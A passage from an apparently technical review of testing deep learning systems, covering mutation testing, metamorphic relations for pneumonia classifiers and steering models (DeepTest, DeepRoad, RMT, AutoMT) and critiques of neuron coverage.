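Fixing the seeds is not always possible. In *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, Rehman and Izurieta (2025) point out that some functions in the deep learning library PyTorch have no repeatable version, and that forcing repeatability can slow training. They instead accept the randomness and compare groups of networks.

They tested two classifiers that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. For each relation, they trained 30 networks on the original images and 30 on transformed ones. The transformations were a slight blur, a slight sharpening, a vertical flip, a mirror image, a half-turn, scattered dots and a small rectangle near the border. None of these should noticeably change how the trained networks classify a given patient.

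They then compared the two groups' outputs for individual X-rays. The simplest method was a majority vote, which reports a violation if most networks in one group output "pneumonia" and most in the other output "normal". A chi-square test, or Fisher's exact test when the counts are small, checks whether the proportions of the two outputs differ between the groups by more than chance would explain. If 25 of 30 networks output "pneumonia" in one group and 23 of 30 in the other, for example, chance could easily explain the difference. A t-test and a permutation test compare the groups' average probabilities for the diagnosis, which can reveal a shift even when every network classifies the X-ray the same way.

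Of the 103 mutants, 14 were usable, seven for each classifier. The seven relations together killed six of the seven mutants (85.71 per cent) for each classifier, whichever statistical method Rehman and Izurieta used. With majority voting, the best single relation killed four mutants of one classifier and five of the other, but with the t-test, the rectangle relation alone killed all six of those mutants in both.

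In both classifiers, the surviving mutant made every trained network return the same answer with the same probability for every X-ray, which is an extreme case of a consistent error. Measuring accuracy would probably have revealed it, because a constant answer can be right for at most 62.5 per cent of the 624 test images, the 390 that show pneumonia.

The high score is hard to interpret without the corresponding false alarm rate. At the 5 per cent significance level, testing one relation on ten X-rays would produce at least one false alarm for about 40 per cent of correct programs, if the ten checks were independent. Rehman and Izurieta first confirmed that the transformations had no significant effect on the overall accuracy of the correct classifiers, but that check is much less sensitive than the tests on individual X-rays used to decide whether a mutant was killed. A method that raised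 an alarm for every program with varying output would also have killed six of the seven mutants, missing only the one with constant output. Running the same tests on the unmutated classifiers, with fresh groups of 30 networks, would show how often the method raises false alarms.

### Whether planted bugs resemble real ones

The case for mutants rests on two old assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write nearly correct code, so their mistakes resemble small changes to correct code. The coupling effect holds that tests that catch simple errors also catch more complex ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites good evidence for this in ordinary software, including a Google study in which tests written to kill mutants also detected real bugs.

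One study used 86 reproducible, real faults in deep learning systems to compare two mutation tools. DeepCrime imitates mistakes that developers have reported, such as wrong labels or a poor learning rate, and retrains the network each time. DeepMutation++ alters a trained network, for example by adding noise to its weights.

Because training is random, they trained each version five times. For every test input t that the correct network classifies correctly, let m_t be the share of trainings in which the mutant gets it wrong, and f_t the same share for the program with the real fault. Their two measures are

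coupling = Σ min(m_t, f_t) / Σ m_t

overlap = Σ min(m_t, f_t) / Σ max(m_t, f_t).

Suppose a mutant always causes failures on 10 images and the real fault always causes failures on 40, with 6 images in common. The coupling is 6/10 = 0.6, so most images that expose the mutant also expose the fault. But the overlap is only 6/44, or about 0.14, because the mutant shares only 6 of the fault's 40 images.

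Ahmed and colleagues found roughly this. For most of DeepCrime's types of change, the median coupling was above 0.5, while the median overlap ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25. DeepMutation++ did significantly worse on both measures. DeepCrime's mutants are therefore better stand-ins for real faults, although they reproduce only a small part of what real faults do. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) also uses them to evaluate tools that locate and repair faults.

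DeepCrime is also slow because every mutant has to be trained. In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) try to avoid this training by using a second neural network to predict how a given mistake would have changed the trained weights. On 12 real faults, its mutants had a median overlap of 0.181, compared with 0.130 for DeepCrime and 0.058 for DeepMutation++. As a control, they changed the weights by the same amount in random directions, which gave 0.117. Only the advantage over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. The comparison has little statistical power with 12 faults, but so far it does not establish that imitating a specific mistake works better than random noise of the same size.

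Mutants from both DeepCrime and TensorMutation were typically milder than the real faults. This may be partly because developers are more likely to notice and report faults with obvious effects, which would skew collections of real faults towards severe ones. Few reported faults are usable. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could reproduce only about 3 per cent of the faults they examined on GitHub and Stack Overflow.

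Neither of the experiments on deep image classifiers used mutants of this kind. Dwarakanath and colleagues relied on MutPy, which makes generic changes to Python code, and Rehman and Izurieta added some mutants by hand. Their scores show that the relations can expose certain errors in data handling and training code, but are a poor basis for estimating what share of developers' actual mistakes the relations would catch.

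The mix of real faults suggests that metamorphic tests could catch a smaller share of them. Of the 86 faults that Ahmed and colleagues collected, 33 involved the activation function (the nonlinear function that each neuron applies) and 34 involved settings such as the learning rate or the number of epochs, with some faults in both groups. Dwarakanath and colleagues had excluded mutants that changed only such settings. Permuting the colour channels would probably not reveal a learning rate that is too low, because the network would learn about equally badly from both versions of the data.

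## Artificial weather and lighting on steering models

DeepTest and DeepRoad, two tools that researchers presented in 2018, look for weaknesses that steering networks acquire in training by altering recorded road scenes. Both teams tried their tools on entries to a 2016 contest, run by the online education company Udacity, to predict a car's steering angle from camera images.

### Three models and nine transformations

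For DeepTest, Tian and colleagues chose three high-ranking entries that ran on Keras, the library their tool supported. Rambo, which came second, takes the differences among three consecutive frames as input and merges the outputs of three convolutional networks. Chauffeur, which came third, uses a convolutional network to extract features from each frame, then passes the features from the last 100 frames to a recurrent network, whose loops let earlier inputs influence later outputs. Epoch, which came sixth, is a single convolutional network. Its trained weights were not public, so Tian and colleagues trained it themselves.

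They altered the frames in nine ways:

| Transformation | Effect on the frame | Range of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Adds a constant to every pixel value | 10 to 100 |
| Contrast | Multiplies every pixel value by a constant | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Translation | Shifts the picture sideways and vertically | 10 to 100 pixels |
| Scaling | Enlarges the picture | 1.5 to 6 times |
| Shearing | Slants the picture horizontally | Factor of −1.0 to −0.1 |
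| Rotation | Turns the picture | 3° to 30° |
| Blurring | Smooths the picture with one of four filters | Ten filter settings |
| Fog | Combines several Photoshop filters | One effect |
| Rain | Combines several Photoshop filters | One effect |

Some of these settings go far beyond normal driving. A frame rotated by 30° or enlarged six times doesn't show what a forward-facing camera would record on that stretch of road, so the original steering angle may no longer be correct.

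### Searching for inactive neurons

The transformations can be combined in far too many ways to try them all. Tian and colleagues therefore searched for combinations that raise neuron coverage, a measure from *DeepXplore* (2017), a paper by Pei, Cao and colleagues. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs T activates:

NC(T) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (number of all neurons).

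The tester chooses the threshold t. If a picture of a car pushes five of a network's eight neurons above t, the coverage is 5/8, or 0.625.

Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. In *DeepXplore*, ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code of every network tested but activated at most 34 per cent of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. Pei and colleagues reasoned that each neuron tends to detect a particular feature, so an inactive neuron represents an untested learned rule.

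DeepXplore itself uses differential testing. It starts from an image x that several networks all assign to category c, and changes x step by step to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − a·F_j(x)[c] + b·f_n(x).

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to category c, the sum runs over all the networks except j, and f_n is the output of a neuron n that is still inactive. Increasing the expression keeps most of the networks at c, pushes network j away from c and activates neuron n. The weights a and b balance these goals. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left on a road scene but turned right into the guard rail on a slightly darker version.

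DeepTest needs only one network. It applies two randomly chosen transformations to a frame and checks whether the result activates any neuron that no earlier image has activated. If it does, DeepTest keeps the new image as a starting point for further changes and prioritizes those transformations in the next attempts. After a set number of failures, it moves on to another image.

This greedy search raised coverage with few images. At a threshold of 0.2, a hundred original frames activated 46 per cent of the neurons in Chauffeur's convolutional network. Applying the seven simple transformations separately, at ten settings each, produced 7,000 images and raised coverage to 75 per cent. The search reached 88 per cent with 254 images. For Epoch, the three figures were 25, 41 and 51 per cent.

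To show that coverage is related to driving, Tian and colleagues measured its rank correlation with the predicted steering angle. The correlation was 0.78 for Epoch, but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. All three values are statistically significant, but even a negligible correlation will be significant with enough images. The correlations also don't measure whether coverage is higher when the angle is wrong.

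### A relation that uses human labels

Tian and colleagues considered it too strict to require the same angle for both frames. Their relation is instead

(θ̂ − θ_t)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig.

Here θ̂ is the human label of the original frame, θ_t is the network's output for the transformed frame and MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the original frames. The tester chooses λ.

The test therefore needs labels. It measures the network's error on the transformed frame against the correct answer for the original frame. The network's output for the original frame affects the test only through the average error. Steering labels are easy to collect because a car can record what its driver does, but the test can't use footage without such a record.

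The label shows which of the two outputs is wrong, which comparing them with each other does not. The network seems to have rarely been wrong on the original frames. For the frames that violated the relation, the mean squared error was 0.035 before the transformation and 0.41 after it.

The tolerance, however, grows with the network's error. Tian and colleagues scaled the angles so that 1 stands for 25°, the car's largest steering angle. If the published errors use this scale, then at λ = 5 Rambo (error 0.05) may deviate from the human driver by √(5 × 0.05) × 25 = 12.5° before the test reports a violation. Chauffeur (0.06) may deviate by 13.7° and Epoch (0.10) by 17.7°. Although the test uses labels, a model with a constant bias still passes, because the bias also increases MSE_orig.

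Tian and colleagues also needed a way to leave out transformations that change the correct answer, such as large rotations. They kept a simple transformation at a given setting only if

|MSE_transformed − MSE_orig| ≤ ε,

that is, only if the network's average error on the transformed frames stayed close to its error on the originals. This filter can't tell a transformation that changes the correct angle from one that the network handles badly, since both raise the average error. For Chauffeur with ε = 0.03, the average error may be at most 0.09. At λ = 5 every violation has a squared error above 0.30, so at most 30 per cent of the frames at any setting can be violations. If a certain blur ruined Chauffeur's steering on half of all frames, the filter would remove that blur and none of these failures would count.

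They did not apply the filter to fog and rain, which they assumed would leave the correct steering angle unchanged, or to the images from the greedy search, which combine several transformations.

### From 29,649 violations to none

The number of violations depends heavily on the two thresholds. The table gives selected totals for the three models together.

| λ | Simple, ε = 0.01 | Simple, ε = 0.03 | Simple, ε = 0.05 | Fog | Rain | Greedy search |
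|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,666 | 23,391 | 29,649 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 1,396 | 2,414 | 3,376 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 95 | 330 | 641 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 7 | 13 | 89 | 189 | 3,732 | 287 | 721 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 23 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

For the simple transformations, the same networks and images produce anywhere from 29,649 violations to none depending on the two thresholds, so a count means little without them. Neither threshold comes from an analysis of how far a car can deviate before it leaves its lane. The fog and greedy-search counts fall much more slowly as λ rises, so many of those violations are large errors under any reasonable tolerance.

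Tian and colleagues' overall figure of 6,339 violations is for λ = 5 and ε = 0.03. (Their text swaps the totals for rain and fog, but their tables agree with each other.) The violations were very unevenly spread:

| Transformation | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Greedy search | 89 | 65 | 666 |
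| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 |

Rambo in fog accounts for 65 per cent of all the violations, and the other combinations account for the remaining 2,227. Epoch was the least accurate of the three models on the original frames but has the fewest violations, perhaps partly because its tolerance is wider.

Tian and colleagues reviewed the reported violations and agreed that 130 were false alarms, in which the model's steering was safe. The false alarm rate was 2 per cent overall, but it ranged from 0.8 per cent for fog to 8.2 per cent for the simple transformations, with 5.6 per cent for the greedy search. They describe this check as subjective and approximate. They were also checking their own tool, and independent raters might have judged some cases differently.

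Some images may have had no correct answer. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran the public versions of DeepTest and DeepXplore and found many road scenes that had turned completely white but kept their original labels. A steering error on such an image is not evidence of how well the model drives. DeepTest's settings can turn an image white because pixel values run from 0 to 255. Adding 100 to every pixel and then multiplying by 3 gives at least 300 everywhere, which an image program cuts off at 255, or pure white.

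### Weather from an image-translation network

In *DeepRoad*, Zhang and colleagues objected that DeepTest's weather looks artificial. Its fog dims the whole picture and adds a smoky pattern, but real fog thickens with distance. Its rain is lines drawn over a dry scene, whereas real rain wets the camera or windscreen and blurs the view. They argued that when a model fails on such a picture, it is hard to know whether the model or the test is at fault.

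The artificial weather came from UNIT, a neural network that translates images from one style to another. An encoder E₁ compresses a sunny frame i into a code that should describe the scene independently of the weather. A generator G₂ turns the code into a snowy picture, so the transformation is τ(i) = G₂(E₁(i)). A second encoder and generator, E₂ and G₁, turn snowy pictures into sunny ones.

UNIT doesn't need sunny and snowy pictures of the same road. During training it pursues three goals together:

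- Each encoder and its matching generator should reproduce the original picture.
- The generated pictures should fool a discriminator, a further network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones.
- Translating a frame into snow and back should restore it, so G₁(E₂(G₂(E₁(i)))) should be close to i.

The last goal makes UNIT less likely to change the course of the road, but doesn't prevent it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that trees or cars may disappear, and that they had no good objective measure of how realistic the pictures were, so readers had to judge from examples.

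The weather images used to train UNIT also came from only two YouTube videos, with 1,000 frames of snow from one and 1,000 frames of rain from the other. The preprint by Zhang and colleagues lists the rain video as an hour-long recording of rain on a car roof. They manually removed frames that showed moving wipers.

DeepRoad checks a pure invariance relation with a fixed error bound, so it needs no labels and applies the same tolerance to every model. Zhang and colleagues tested Chauffeur again, along with two other contest entries, Autumn and Rwightman.

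| Weather | Model | Above 10° | Above 20° | Above 30° | Above 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The counts for snow and rain are hard to compare because Zhang and colleagues used two recordings, of 15,212 and 5,614 frames, and don't state which one each run used. Autumn's count in snow is too high to have come from the shorter recording alone. If the rain run used only the shorter one, Chauffeur's smaller count in rain may be partly due to there being fewer frames.

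Zhang and colleagues suggest that such counts also measure how robust the models are, and that Rwightman is the most robust of the three. But a model that reacts weakly to everything in the picture would also score well. In the contest, where entrants' predictions had to match a human driver's steering, Rwightman finished below the other two.

### The same count at every error bound

In rain, Autumn has 5,279 violations whether the bound is 10° or 40°, so the two steering angles differ by more than 40° in every violating pair. This is odd, because a model that misjudges some rainy scenes should produce many small deviations and fewer large ones, as Chauffeur does. If the run used the shorter recording, the violations occurred on 94 per cent of its frames.

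Deviations this large are hard to explain as poor judgement of a wet road. Tian and colleagues give 25° as the largest steering angle in the Udacity data, and the recordings show highway driving, where most angles should be small. If both papers measure angles the same way, Autumn's output on one of the two frames must often have been outside the car's steering range.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that Autumn does badly because it is a purely convolutional network that makes no use of earlier frames. But they also say that Autumn bases its steering on optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the picture from one frame to the next, which it can't compute without an earlier frame.

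This suggests another hypothesis. UNIT translates each frame separately, so it may draw the rain and the road texture slightly differently each time. Nobody would notice this in a single image, but the optical flow would contain motion that never took place, and Autumn would receive an input unlike anything in its training data. The 5,279 violations would then be false alarms caused by flickering images. A coding error in the image preparation step could produce the same pattern.

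Testers could check this by comparing the flow computed from the original frames with the flow computed from the translated ones. They could also run Autumn on real video of a rainy drive, in which the rain moves naturally. If it steered sensibly there, the translated frames would be the cause of the errors.

Something similar may have happened to Rambo in DeepTest's fog, since Rambo works with differences among three frames, and fog that dims the scene makes those differences smaller. But Rambo had only 27 violations in artificial rain, which suggests that not all added weather disturbs it. The rain pattern may have stayed the same from frame to frame and so cancelled out in the differences.

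All five models in the two studies date from 2016 and are small. Epoch, for example, has 2,500 neurons, and Chauffeur has fewer than 2,000. The Udacity training set in *DeepRoad* contains 33,805 frames, all of them sunny. Zhang and colleagues expect that a larger dataset and a more robust model would greatly reduce the number of inconsistencies. The counts therefore don't show how often a current driving system would fail, although the same procedure can test one. Image generation has also advanced, and newer tests in simulators use scenes made by diffusion models.

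### Rejecting unfamiliar images

The conference version of *DeepRoad* adds a second tool, which checks incoming images while the car is driving. If an image is too different from the training data, the system should warn the driver instead of steering.

The tool passes each image through VGGNet, an existing image classifier, and records features that describe the image's content and texture. It reduces these features to three coordinates and calculates the image's average distance to the 100 nearest training images. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the tool classifies the image as invalid.

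Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on 600 real images of each kind of weather. At a threshold of 2.5, it rejected all the rainy images and 85 per cent of the snowy ones, but also 21 per cent of the sunny ones. A car that handed back control on a fifth of ordinary frames would be of little use, and raising the threshold would make the tool accept more snowy images.

The test also confounds weather with the source of the images. The sunny images came from the Udacity recordings, as did the training data, while the rainy and snowy ones came from YouTube and showed different roads through different cameras. The tool may have detected these differences as much as the weather. Including sunny frames from YouTube would have shown how much of the distance was due to the cameras and roads.

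Unlike a metamorphic test, this check does not use the steering angle, so it can reject a snowy frame on which the model would have steered correctly or accept a sunny one on which the model steers off the road.

### Whether neuron coverage tracks faults

DeepTest's search assumes that images which activate more neurons are more likely to expose faults, but its results don't show whether this is true. The search produced 1,339 images across the three models. If Tian and colleagues counted violations on these same images, 820 violations amount to 61 per cent. But each image had also gone through several transformations, and none had gone through the ε filter. A fair comparison would use random combinations of the same number of transformations, but Tian and colleagues compared guided and random combinations only by coverage.

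One of their results suggests that coverage can miss changes that matter. Each simple transformation raised the coverage of Chauffeur's recurrent network, which produces the steering angle, by a median of 0.4 per cent or less. Yet Chauffeur violated the relation 152 times on images transformed in these ways.

Neuron coverage also depends on the activation threshold, which the tester chooses. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' study, the original test images activated an average of 86 per cent of the neurons at a threshold of 0, 23 per cent at 0.2 and 1.2 per cent at 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and adds that faulty behaviour can still occur at 100 per cent coverage.

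Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption most directly. They took two standard methods for creating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards more even activity among neurons, which raises coverage. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images for eight networks, two of which predict steering angles. They then calculated how strongly coverage correlated with the share of images the network got wrong.

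Of 64 correlations, only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. For the steering network DAVE-2 at DeepTest's threshold of 0.2, the correlations were −0.17 and −0.16. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and could make a test suite one-sided. In one suite that had contained equal numbers of each handwritten digit, raising the coverage led the network to label 45 per cent of the images as eights.

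The design of the experiment may exaggerate the negative result. The extra term rewards activating more neurons, so the method has to divide its small changes to the image between doing that and fooling the network. As the weight of the term rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65 to 35 per cent. We would expect some decline whether or not coverage is a useful measure. The experiment is good evidence against maximising coverage when generating tests, but weaker evidence about test sets of ordinary photographs that happen to differ in coverage.

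Harel-Canada and colleagues also explain why high coverage need not mean thorough testing. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture containing both activates both neurons and completes coverage, but the tester has still not seen how the network reacts to a stop sign on an empty road. With n neurons, there are 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and maximum coverage may involve just one of them.

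*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the faults found by coverage-based methods to their deliberate search for adversarial examples, not to the coverage itself. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) found that coverage-guided methods find fewer defects than methods that follow the gradient towards a wrong answer. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated their work and confirmed this result.

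Researchers have proposed many refinements to neuron coverage, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) examines how well such criteria work for language models. One refinement, Neural Coverage, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, without using a threshold. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show that a larger test set can then appear to cover less. If two inputs give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's inventors avoid this by ignoring any input that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.4 per cent.

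Kim and colleagues also point out that, to their knowledge, nearly all researchers in this area, including those critical of coverage, have judged it mainly by its response to adversarial examples. They have hardly considered other faults, such as mistakes in the model's code or badly chosen settings. Kim and colleagues recommend using real faults or DeepCrime's mutants. In a small trial with 101 such mutants, the original test images killed 44 and slightly perturbed copies killed 46, although the perturbations had not changed any of the original network's predictions. The trial compared two sets of images, not two levels of coverage, so it does not show whether coverage helps to find such faults.

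### Retraining on fog and rain

Tian and colleagues also tried to repair a model. They added artificial fog and rain to the frames of one Udacity recording and retrained Epoch on a random 66 per cent of the resulting images and its original training data. They measured its error on the remaining 34 per cent and on the clear versions of those frames.

| Test images | Error before retraining | Error after retraining |
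|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 |

After retraining, Epoch's error fell by 44 per cent in fog and 46 per cent in rain. The new training images kept the human labels of the original frames, so retraining did not reinforce Epoch's incorrect predictions.

The original failures were stronger evidence of a weakness than these gains are of better driving in bad weather. Consecutive video frames look almost alike, so with a random split, nearly every test frame had close neighbours among the training images, with almost the same steering angle. Epoch could do well by memorizing that stretch of road. The fog and rain also came from the same Photoshop filters in training and testing, and a network can learn to ignore a particular filter without learning anything about real fog.

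After retraining, Epoch's error was lower in artificial rain (0.07) than in clear weather (0.09). Rain doesn't make a road easier to see, so the difference may come from the retraining data, which included rainy images of this recording but not the clear ones.

The retraining experiment also had no control group. Retraining on the same number of clear frames from the recording would have shown how much of the improvement came from the additional footage. Pei and colleagues were more careful in *DeepXplore*. They compared retraining on their generated images with retraining on the same number of random or adversarial images, and found that their images gave up to 3 per cent higher accuracy.

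The same difficulty arises whenever developers retrain a model on the images that violated a relation and then check that relation again. The training data now includes the transformation, so a low violation rate shows that the model has learned to handle it. To test whether the model also steers better in fog, developers would need a recording of a different road in real fog, with a human driver's steering for comparison.

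## Relations taken from traffic rules

A driving model that never detects pedestrians can pass every weather test, because those tests only require its steering to stay the same. To reveal this fault, a tester needs a scene in which the output should change, and traffic rules describe many such scenes. In New South Wales, for example, drivers must slow down and prepare to stop when pedestrians are close to the road.

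*A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presents RMT, a tool that turns traffic rules into directional relations. DeepTest and DeepRoad have a few fixed relations, but RMT lets testers write their own in English.

### From a sentence to a formula

RMT accepts rules of the form "If …, then …". For example, if "a pedestrian appears on the roadside", the car must "slow down at least 30%".

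RMT compares the nouns in the first half of the sentence with a list of things found in traffic scenes, such as lanes, signs, vehicles and weather. A noun matches if its similarity score is above 0.75, so "person" (0.89) would also count as "pedestrian". RMT then matches the verb, "appears", to the closest of three operations: add, remove and replace. The result is an instruction to add a pedestrian at the roadside.

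In the second half, "slow" stands for a decrease, "at least" for a lower limit and "30%" for its size. If x₁ is the speed that the model predicts for the original picture and x₂ the speed for the edited one, the relation is

(x₁ − x₂) / x₁ ≥ 0.30.

Suppose the model predicts 50 km/h without a pedestrian and 46 km/h with one, a drop of 8 per cent. The model passes if the rule only requires the car to slow down (x₁ > x₂), but fails if the rule requires a drop of 10 per cent. To meet the 30 per cent rule, it would have to predict 35 km/h or less. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car needs about 15 per cent less distance to stop from 46 km/h than from 50 km/h, and about half as much from 35 km/h.

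The formula does not limit the speed. A model that drives at 80 km/h where the limit is 50 and slows to 56 for the pedestrian meets the 30 per cent rule. A car waiting at a red light violates even the weaker rule because it can't go any slower.

### Seven rules and three models

RMT edits the pictures in three ways. It adds a pedestrian or a sign by cutting one out of another picture and pasting it at the edge of the road. It finds the edge from a label map, which marks every pixel as road, sky, building and so on, and it skips the picture if another object already occupies the spot. It removes lane lines or replaces buildings with trees by changing the labels, and Pix2pixHD, an image-generating network, then redraws the scene. It creates night scenes with UNIT, the network DeepRoad uses to add snow and rain.

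Deng and colleagues trained three networks, Epoch, VGG16 and ResNet101, on road images from the A2D2 dataset, with separate versions for speed and steering. They then applied seven rules to 942 test images. The table gives the number of violations.

| Change to the scene | Required output | Image pairs | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a pedestrian | Lower speed | 532 | 294 | 46 | 68 |
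| Add a speed limit sign | Lower speed | 425 | 244 | 39 | 63 |
| Add a pedestrian | Speed at least 30% lower | 532 | 521 | 509 | 510 |
| Add a pedestrian, then a closer one | Lower speed, then lower still | 335 | 239 | 115 | 74 |
| Remove the lane lines | Same steering | 476 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Replace buildings with trees | Same steering | 604 | 9 | 256 | 0 |
| Change day to night | Lower speed | 942 | 877 | 273 | 226 |

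On the original images, the three speed models were almost equally accurate, with average errors between 3.02 and 3.30. They differed much more when tested with the relations. Epoch failed to slow down for 55 per cent of the added pedestrians, and VGG16 for only 9 per cent.

Epoch also shows what invariance relations can miss. Its steering version had only nine violations in 1,080 pairs, which could mean that it is robust or that it hardly reacts to the image. The failures of its speed version make the second explanation more plausible, although they come from a separately trained network. At night, Epoch's predicted speed failed to fall in 93 per cent of pairs, and because two predicted speeds are rarely exactly equal, it must usually have risen.

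Passing the pedestrian test is weak evidence that a model has recognised the pedestrian. If the pasted figure raised or lowered the predicted speed at random, the speed would still fall in about half of all pairs, and Epoch did no better than that. VGG16 and ResNet101 predicted a lower speed in about nine out of ten pairs, too often for chance, but they might do the same for any dark shape at the roadside. Pasting in a bush of the same size would have tested this.

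Deng and colleagues use a two-step rule to address the problem. It requires the speed to drop further when the pedestrian is closer, so x₁ > x₂ > x₃. Three outputs in random order would violate this rule 83 per cent of the time. Epoch violated it in 71 per cent of cases, VGG16 in 34 per cent and ResNet101 in 22 per cent.

For the two steering rules, they allowed a difference of 1.39°. They derived this from DeepRoad's smallest error bound, 10°, assuming that DeepRoad measures the angle of the steering wheel (−180° to 180°) rather than that of the road wheels. If they are right, the deviations of more than 40° that DeepRoad reported for the Autumn model were physically possible after all.

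### How large a drop to require

The 30 per cent rule accounts for 1,540 of the 4,439 violations, more than a third, although it uses the same pictures as the first rule. The next table shows how the share of violations changes with the required drop in speed when RMT adds a pedestrian.

| Required drop | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 55.3% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| 10% | 96.8% | 88.7% | 88.9% |
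| 30% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| 50% | 98.7% | 97.2% | 96.8% |

(Deng and colleagues' own threshold table gives 86.47 per cent for VGG16 in the first row. The count of 46 out of 532 shows that the decimal point has slipped.)

In about 80 per cent of pairs, VGG16 slowed down by less than 10 per cent. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether it is judged to react correctly to pedestrians nearly always or almost never. The testers chose the 30 per cent threshold themselves rather than taking it from a traffic rule. A defensible threshold would depend on the pedestrian's distance and the car's speed.

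The training data may explain the small drops. The networks learned to predict how fast a human driver was going when the camera took the picture. A driver who has only just seen a pedestrian is still going at nearly the old speed, so a small drop may accurately predict the speed that would have been recorded, even though it would be a poor instruction for a car.

To find out whether people agreed with the relations, Deng and colleagues recruited 64 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded three with less than a year's driving experience. The other 61 rated VGG16's predictions for 345 image pairs on a scale from 1 (unreasonable) to 7 (reasonable).

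Under most rules, the median rating for predictions that violated the relation was 6, so the raters found them reasonable. Ratings were lower only for the tree and night rules, averaging about 4 and 5. These results mostly contradict Deng and colleagues' conclusion that the raters regarded violations as potential errors.

Only about 5 per cent of the pedestrian pairs in the sample were violations. VGG16 violated the 30 per cent rule on nearly all of the pedestrian pictures, so Deng and colleagues must have sorted the pairs by the weaker rule. The raters gave a median of 6 to the pairs that satisfied the weaker rule, most of which probably had a drop of less than 10 per cent. By the raters' standard, many of VGG16's 509 violations of the 30 per cent rule would be false alarms.

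### Relations written by language models

People still have to choose the rules for RMT and phrase them suitably, though language models can do part of this work. Li and colleagues, in their survey of relation generation, describe a study in which ChatGPT generated relations for testing an automated parking module. The quality of the relations varied with the complexity of the system, the detail of the scenario and even the number of relations requested, and people had to check them.

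Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOMT*, divide the work among several language-model agents. The first agent reads a traffic rule and writes a relation in three parts. For a Californian rule about stopping at red lights, the relation is:

- Given that the car approaches an intersection,
- when AutoMT adds a red light at the roadside,
- then the car should slow down.

The "given" part, which RMT's template lacks, limits the relation to suitable scenes. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B) each generate a version of the relation. GPT-4o then answers three yes-or-no questions about each version, such as whether its parts are consistent, and AutoMT stores the best-scoring version in a database.

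A second agent describes the weather, road type and nearby objects in a recorded scene and adds the car's speed and steering. A third agent searches the database for a relation that fits the scene, preferring those it has used least. It then edits the picture with an image generator, and a video model called VISTA extends the edited picture into a short clip.

Liang and colleagues applied AutoMT to 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules, with 217 recorded scenes from Germany and 167 from California. They compared it with three simpler methods. In the first, GPT-4o generated relations without being given any traffic rules. In the second, it was given the rules but not AutoMT's fixed vocabulary of road types, changes and expected behaviours. The third method chose at random from nine relations that people had written in earlier studies.

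Many of the generated tests were unusable. In Germany, 41 per cent of AutoMT's tests passed the automated checks, compared with 50 per cent for the relations written by people. In California, the figures were 48 and 39 per cent. The main cause of failure was the image editor, which often did not make the requested change. AutoMT's advantage was the variety of its valid tests, which contained 46 different changes to the scene, including a collision ahead and a dust storm.

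AutoMT also found the highest violation rates for all six driving models in both regions, from 9 to 28 per cent. Its largest lead, 20.55 percentage points, was over GPT-4o with traffic rules. Its lead over the relations written by people was at most 14.28 points.

A higher violation rate may include more false alarms, so it is not necessarily better. AutoMT's threshold also depends on the other models in the test. To pass a "slow down" test, a model's speed must fall below a bound based on how much the six models' predictions vary. One erratic model could therefore change the results of the other five in the same scene.

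### Who checks the rule

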